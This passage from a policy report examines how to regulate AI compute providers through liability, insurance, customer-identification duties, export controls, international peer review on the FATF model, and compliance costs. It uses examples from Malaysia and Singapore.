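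Insurance works only if the insurer can tell careful providers from careless ones. If everybody paid the same premium, an insured provider would have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An insurer would need to examine customer files and complaints much as a regulator does, and it has almost no record of losses to set prices from. One flaw in widely used software could also lead to claims against many providers at once.

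Insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, acts of war and some attacks by foreign states. The exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing is a particular problem in aiding and abetting cases, because the evidence that proves the victims' case may also show that the insurer doesn't have to pay. The law could require insurers to pay the victims anyway, and then let the insurers recover the money from the provider.

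The nuclear industry offers a precedent for covering very large losses. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than the policy covers, to contribute to a shared fund. Compute providers could do the same, which would give each a reason to worry about careless rivals. But a careful provider might reasonably object to paying for a competitor that had ignored warnings.

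#### Indemnities

The neocloud's contracts could require customers to indemnify it, which means covering its losses from any claims their conduct causes. An indemnity from a large AI developer is valuable and gives the developer its own reason to prevent misuse, but one from a month-old company that has disappeared is worthless. Victims can still sue the neocloud, because they never agreed to the contract.

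A guarantee from the customer's parent company, or a large deposit, would be more useful. Either would provide money for damages, and a guarantee would also test the customer's account of who owns it, since a secret owner would be reluctant to sign. But a deposit large enough to cover a $500 million attack would be more than a hundred times the value of the $4.3 million contract, so no honest start-up could pay it.

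### What to leave to the courts

Providers *benefit* little from following up a warning about a customer who pays on time, so they need some legal pressure to do it. An outsider can *check* compliance after an attack by comparing the warnings with the provider's replies. A court is better suited to judging this than most of the practices considered so far, because the dispute is about one customer and a few dated messages. A regulator could inspect complaint desks in advance but would struggle to write a rule for how seriously to take each message.

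Problems with *tracing and payment* limit what courts can do. Liability is most useful when the harm is moderate, the account can be identified and the provider can pay. It is least useful for the worst attacks, because the damage could exceed the provider's assets and the attackers will probably work hardest to hide. Liability therefore can't replace duties to identify large customers and secure models, which have to apply in advance. *Location* also limits liability, since hospitals in Ohio may win a judgment against a neocloud in Malaysia that has no property in the United States to seize.

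*Switching* is less of a problem because liability can apply to every provider in a country. It is a problem mainly in individual cases, where a neocloud argues that the customer would have used another provider.

Legislatures should address the failure in the hospital example by statute. A provider that receives a credible written warning about a large customer should have to investigate within a few days, and pay for harm that a reasonable response would have prevented, including the hospitals' financial losses. Once the victims show that the provider ignored the warning and that its machines ran the attack, the provider should have to prove that the customer could have obtained the same computing power elsewhere in time. Providers above a certain size should also have to carry insurance, up to an amount that insurers are willing to sell. To discourage false warnings from competitors, the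 statute should protect a provider that investigates promptly and records its reasons for continuing to serve the customer, even if that decision turns out to be wrong.

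## Which providers and countries each rule misses

Officials and researchers have mostly designed these rules for cloud companies that own their chips and rent them directly to customers. Much computing power reaches users in other ways, and a customer who wants to avoid a rule can look for a provider or country that the rule doesn't cover.

### Gaps by type of provider

The table assumes that the provider's country has adopted the identification and reporting duties proposed earlier. The United States has not.

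| Provider | Domestic law | US remote-access rule | Liability | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Applies in full | Applies to its foreign sites only | Can pay for most harm | Public pressure has some effect |
| Neocloud | Applies, at a higher relative cost | Applies to its foreign sites only | May be unable to pay | Depends on its chip supplier |
| Reseller or marketplace | Applies only if the law covers resale | Applies if somebody knows the end user | Hard to show who knew what | Weak |
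| Colocation landlord | May fall outside the definition | Falls mainly on the tenant with the chips | Knows little about users | Can bind only its tenants |
| AI company with its own data centres | Applies, but no outside provider checks it | Applies abroad if it serves restricted companies | Pays for its own conduct | Judges itself |
| Foreign cloud with non-US chips | Depends on its own government | Mostly out of reach | Hard to sue from abroad | No pressure from Nvidia |

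The main gap in domestic law concerns AI companies that run their own data centres. When Google trains a model on its own machines, the regulator can't check Google's figures against an outside provider's.

When a developer runs its own chips, electricity bills and chip purchase records can partly make up for the lack of an outside provider. If a developer reports 60,000 H100s but has 100,000, its sites will draw about 56 megawatts more than the report implies, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Purchase records help less with Google, which designs many of its own chips, although the factory that makes them also keeps records. None of this evidence shows what the chips were used for, so a regulator needs the power to send auditors to read an in-house developer's logs.

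The remote-access rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, and no federal law requires their operators to identify who owns a customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what he will do. If those companies built more at home instead, the gap would grow because a larger share of the world's chips would be outside the rule.

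Liability works badly when several resellers are between the machines and the user. Suppose a neocloud supplies a reseller in Singapore, which supplies a reseller in Dubai, which supplies the customer. If each of the three companies has an 80% chance of correctly recording and passing on the customer's identity, the chance that the neocloud's file has the right name is 51% (0.8³). A victim may then find no company that both knew who the customer was and could have stopped the harm.

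The remote-access rule deals with resellers better on paper because, according to the National Law Review, it covers access through an intermediary. But a reseller that gives a plausible false name may not raise a red flag. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also warns that data centres may have no right under their existing contracts to information about their customers' customers. The company that runs the machines should therefore have to obtain the end user's name before giving access to more than a few hundred chips, however many resellers are involved.

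Voluntary practice has the least effect on foreign clouds that don't need American suppliers. Nvidia can't influence a company that buys its chips from Huawei by threatening to withhold its own. Export controls can still reach chips designed by foreign companies, because the *foreign direct product rule* covers some foreign-made items whose manufacturers relied on American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips, so a powerful European chip made in Taiwan could still need a licence. But BIS has almost no way to inspect a Chinese cloud that runs Chinese chips in China, or to make it comply.

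### How much demand can move

Some of the customers a rule targets will move to providers it doesn't cover. A hypothetical example shows what determines how many move.

In a hypothetical world with 1 million AI chips, a rule covers the owners of 800,000. The targeted customers use 100,000 chips, all rented from covered providers. If a quarter of this demand moves to uncovered providers, the rule still applies to the other 75%. That figure depends on how much demand moves, which the 80% coverage limits because uncovered providers own only 200,000 chips and most of those are already in use.

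The amount of demand that would want to move also depends on price. If the extra amount customers would pay to escape the rule is spread evenly between nothing and $2 per chip-hour, a quarter of the demand would want to move at an extra $1.50, and three-quarters would at an extra $0.50.

| Idle chips at uncovered providers | Extra price per chip-hour | Demand that wants to move | Demand that can move | Still subject to the rule |
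|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.50 | 25,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 90% |
| 40,000 | $1.50 | 25,000 chips | 25,000 chips | 75% |
| 40,000 | $0.50 | 75,000 chips | 40,000 chips | 60% |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | 75,000 chips | 75,000 chips | 25% |

The same rule therefore still covers 90% of the demand it targets when there is a shortage, but only 25% when there is a glut. In the first row, uncovered providers could also raise their extra charge to $1.80, and then only customers using a total of 10,000 chips would still want to move. Targeted customers could get capacity beyond what is idle by outbidding lawful customers, and within a few years uncovered providers can build more data centres.

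These percentages probably overstate the rule's effectiveness. Customers with the most to hide will usually pay the most to move to providers the rule doesn't cover, so the 25% that moves may account for much of the risk. Covering 75% is more reassuring if the aim is to raise the cost of training for all Chinese developers than if it is to find one reckless customer.

Early forecasts for Malaysia suggest that some demand will move towards companies that BIS can easily reach. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to favour US-based customers and operators without links to China. These forecasts cover the whole market and don't show where Chinese customers will go.

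### What other governments require

Chinese companies have rented much of their foreign computing power in Malaysia, where the government has known little about it. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, companies need no licence to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to say who their end users are. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could run about 500,000 H100s if it ran nothing else, but the real number must be much lower, because The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that Malaysian sites also host ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping.

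Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of Malaysia. The permit helps against smuggling but not against rentals. The government now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani says the duty will cover only chips under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The ministry was still collecting information about customers. Operators had never had to disclose this information, and most had promised their clients to keep it confidential. A separate data-centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027.

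Limiting disclosure to American-controlled chips makes sense if Malaysia wants to keep its supply of them, but less sense as a safety measure, because a customer could use a site full of other chips to attack hospitals without appearing in the figures.

Johari has told operators to follow the November rule, but has also asked Washington to clarify how it applies to services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* reports his view that the United States, as the producer, should check buyers and tell Malaysia which companies plan to import chips. BIS expects chip sellers to obtain that information from data centres. Each government may wait for the other to supply a list of customers that neither has.

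Governments can cooperate more easily once a company has been named. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The response was quick, but it covers only the listed companies.

Malaysia has a lot at stake, as data centres and cloud services made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, the cost of complying seems manageable. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst case from CIMB Bank in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of construction is postponed. This would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

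Singapore's government has emphasised its reputation. Its ministries said they "do not condone" companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They also want to secure what they call trusted access to advanced chips for legitimate companies.

Singapore enforces its own laws, which differ from American ones. It has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. Lying about a server's destination is an offence no matter who uses the server, but renting computing power to a Chinese company was not illegal in Singapore before the American rule, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

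The investigation also shows that poor cooperation isn't always the host country's fault. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Digital Minister Josephine Teo says Singapore received very little information from the American server maker Supermicro and told its US counterparts about the problem. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the Justice Department and the FBI did little to help. BIS says it will judge countries partly by how well they cooperate, and that standard would be more persuasive if American agencies answered those countries' requests.

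The European Union regulates providers' security through NIS2 but doesn't require them to identify the owners of large AI customers. When the European Commission announced its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, it wanted instead to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to ensure that highly critical services could use secure clouds based in Europe. A law that helps companies build data centres would be a convenient place to add customer checks, because providers that want faster permits have a reason to accept conditions in return.

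Countries without a frontier developer may find compute providers easier to regulate than AI models. Schwab and colleagues observe that such countries have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. They found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But these countries can regulate data centres on their own territory. Malaysia, for example, can inspect a data centre in Johor and fine the company that runs it, even though it has no power over how a laboratory in California tests its model.

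China's government can already identify many users. Its Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for internet access and several other online services, and the big Chinese cloud providers routinely verify their customers, but foreign investigators can't count on seeing those records. China is trying to depend less on American chips. Reuters reported in late 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. In November 2026, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A common standard that included China would therefore be hard to negotiate for now.

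### The Financial Action Task Force as a model

Banking has a well-tested way of getting countries to adopt similar checks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and the customers' beneficial owners. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations, even though they aren't a treaty.

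Countries review one another. Experts from several governments read a country's laws, then visit to question officials and banks. They grade the laws and, separately, how well the laws work. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the public "grey list". The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on the "black list", and FATF calls on its members to take extra precautions against them.

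Grey-listing seems to reduce the capital flowing into a country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated an average reduction of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other troubles, so some of this decline may have different causes. But a government that believes the estimate has a strong reason to change its laws.

A country has less reason to make beneficial ownership laws work than to pass them. FATF's 2022 review found that 52% of countries had the necessary laws, but only 9% were meeting its standard for effectiveness. Rich members have this problem too. In the *Global Shell Games* experiment, firms in the United States and Britain identified their clients less often than firms in tax havens.

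Critics also object that banks respond to the rules by closing whole groups of accounts, such as those of charities working in war zones, because this is cheaper than checking each one. Some governments have used the recommendations as an excuse to restrict independent organisations. Poorer countries bear most of the consequences of listing, although rich countries have had more influence over the standards. Like those banks, a neocloud could turn away every customer from a listed country.

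A version for compute could start with the few dozen countries that host most AI chips. A short common standard could require providers to identify the owners of anyone renting more than a few hundred chips and keep the records, and require governments to answer one another's requests within a fixed time. Reviewers should place test orders through invented companies, so that a country couldn't pass by enacting a good law without enforcing it. Chip-exporting countries could then ask for more evidence before approving shipments to a listed country.

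BIS already threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, but it alone decides which countries those are. Under peer review, Malaysia would know in advance what it had to do and could contest a poor grade. The United States would probably do badly in its own review, since no federal law requires providers to identify large AI customers. American officials may dislike that prospect, but a poor grade would give Congress another reason to pass such a law.

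### The burden on small providers

Checks cost small providers proportionately more, because much of the expense doesn't depend on size. Suppose two compliance officers and some screening software cost $400,000 a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, a neocloud with 1,000 fully rented H100s earns $17.5 million a year, so the cost is 2.3% of its revenue. A provider with 100,000 chips could spend ten times as much on compliance, and that would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

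A provider with 200 chips would have to spend 11% of its revenue on the same team, which could well put it out of business. But it can't fill an order for several hundred chips, so it wouldn't need the team if the duty began at orders of that size. This is another reason to base the duty on the size of the order. Providers with perhaps 500 to 5,000 chips would bear the heaviest burden, since they can serve a few dangerous customers but have little money for lawyers.

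The remote-access rule burdens these firms even when they fall below its threshold. A foreign operator with 500 H100s can't exceed 12 million TPP by itself, but its chip supplier will still ask about its customers. The operator may have to rewrite its contracts to get the answers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks its customers may have to rewrite theirs too. In five countries, the operator also competes with American companies whose suppliers can avoid a country licence.

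Sharing customer investigations would save neoclouds money. If a customer rents from five neoclouds and each spends the $11,800 estimated earlier on investigating it, the total is $59,000. An accredited service could investigate once and give all five the result. But a customer who fooled the service would fool every neocloud that relied on it, so each provider should remain responsible for watching its own machines and following up on warnings.

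### Whether buyers can do without American chips

Industry groups argue that strict controls will drive customers to other suppliers. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that export controls should not push countries towards alternatives when they ought to be core customers of American companies. He pointed out that Huawei is trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that China plans to invest $142 billion in its semiconductor industry, $67 billion more than the support American firms receive under the CHIPS and Science Act.

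Oxman has an interest in this argument because his members want to sell chips, but it has some support. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank told The Business Times that cloud companies in Malaysia may start buying from several chip makers instead of one. Buyers could also switch providers and keep using the same chips. Heim and colleagues warn that American oversight could make it harder for US clouds to win foreign customers, including governments.

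For now, the evidence that American chips are hard to replace is stronger. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Even if each had matched an H100, together they would have had less than an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of the year. Huawei has probably increased production since then, but Chinese buyers could absorb much more. Developers have also written much of their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it to run on others.

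Johari advised data centres that whoever complies with the American rules can buy the chips, as one would expect from a minister who sees no comparable supplier. The high prices that buyers in China reportedly pay for Nvidia hardware are also consistent with the lack of a comparable alternative.

The November rule also makes it harder for new competitors to appear, because it gives some chip designers fewer ways to show factories that their products don't need a licence. This is mainly meant to keep Chinese designers from using foreign factories, but Holland & Knight expects it to immediately disrupt designers in other countries too, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. The rule may therefore protect American chip makers' lead for a while, but with some harm to friendly countries.

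American chips could still lose their advantage within several years, and lawful buyers are the customers BIS can most easily keep. A British neocloud that waits six months for its Malaysia licence may well try a Chinese supplier, but one that gets it in two weeks has little reason to. Oxman's group supports the administration's request for another $215 million for BIS. Spending some of it on faster licensing would weaken his objection to the controls.
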